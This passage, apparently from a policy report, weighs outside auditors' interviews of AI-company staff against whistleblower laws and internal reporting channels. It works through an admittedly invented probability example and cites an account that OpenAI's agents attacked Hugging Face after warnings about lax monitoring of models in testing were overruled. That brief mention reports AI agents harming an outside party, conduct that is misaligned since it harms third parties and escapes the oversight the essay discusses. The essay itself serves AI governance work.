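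Whistleblower laws are also poorly suited to interviews because they generally protect only employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a danger or a violation. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team stopped running a certain test in March because it was slow. She sees nothing wrong, but the auditor knows that the company still lists the test in its safety framework. Her answer is one of the most useful an interview could produce, yet these laws would generally not protect her because she didn't believe she was reporting a problem. A law that protects interviews should therefore cover any honest answer, whatever the employee thought of it.

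Some failures are also invisible to each person involved. An engineer may know that a check needs two days, while a scheduler knows that the plan allows one. Neither knows of a problem to report, but an auditor who talked to both would see it. Interviews are a good way to find gaps like this and habits that staff no longer notice.

Whistleblowing works better than auditor interviews for serious misconduct that somebody has already recognised, especially when it lies outside the auditor's scope or happens after the auditor has left. An assessor studying one training run will not ask about a breach in another department, but an employee there who is willing to take the risk can report it at any time.

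Both methods work less well when a whole team gains from silence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research on groups that lie together when they share a reward, and suggests that a model release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. Staff may also hold back because a review could show that the company knew about a harm and did nothing, which could count against the company in court.

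### Whether a good channel makes interviews unnecessary

The objection that staff can already raise concerns inside the company has some merit. An internal channel is open all year, can cover every employee, and sends the problem to people who can fix it without exposing trade secrets. SB 53 requires large developers to tell their directors about the reports. Stubben and Welch found that companies whose staff made more use of internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits.

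Arithmetic helps to test it. In the worked example, six of 60 staff know about a skipped check, and ten random interviews reveal it 41% of the time. Suppose that the company has an excellent channel, which each of the six would use with probability 20%, independently of the others. The probability of at least one report is

$$1-(1-0.2)^{6}\approx 0.74$$

The channel therefore works much better than the interviews if the company acts on the reports it receives. Suppose a careful company acts on 90% of such reports and a careless one on 10%. The channel then leads to action about 66% of the time at the careful company, but only about 7% at the careless one. The interviews still reveal the problem 41% of the time at both, or 23% at the careless company if its staff are half as willing to talk. These numbers are invented. An auditor's discovery doesn't fix the problem by itself, but somebody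 outside the company would know about it.

OpenAI may be a real example. Months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin reports this account from the House Democrats' letter, which relies on the New York Times. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from one of them in August.

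If the account is accurate, the employees spoke up and the right people heard them, so a better reporting channel would have changed little. An outside assessor who interviewed the testing team that spring might have heard the same warning and checked what the monitors covered. She might also have agreed with the executives, since companies receive many warnings that come to nothing, but she would not have had a launch date to meet.

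Interviews can't replace the channel either. An auditor who stays for six weeks will miss anything that happens later, and some people will write on a form what they would never say to a stranger. But the channel can help an auditor decide whom to interview. Its records, with reporters' names removed, would show her which teams had raised concerns and how long the company took to respond. She could then interview people on those teams and on a few that had reported nothing.
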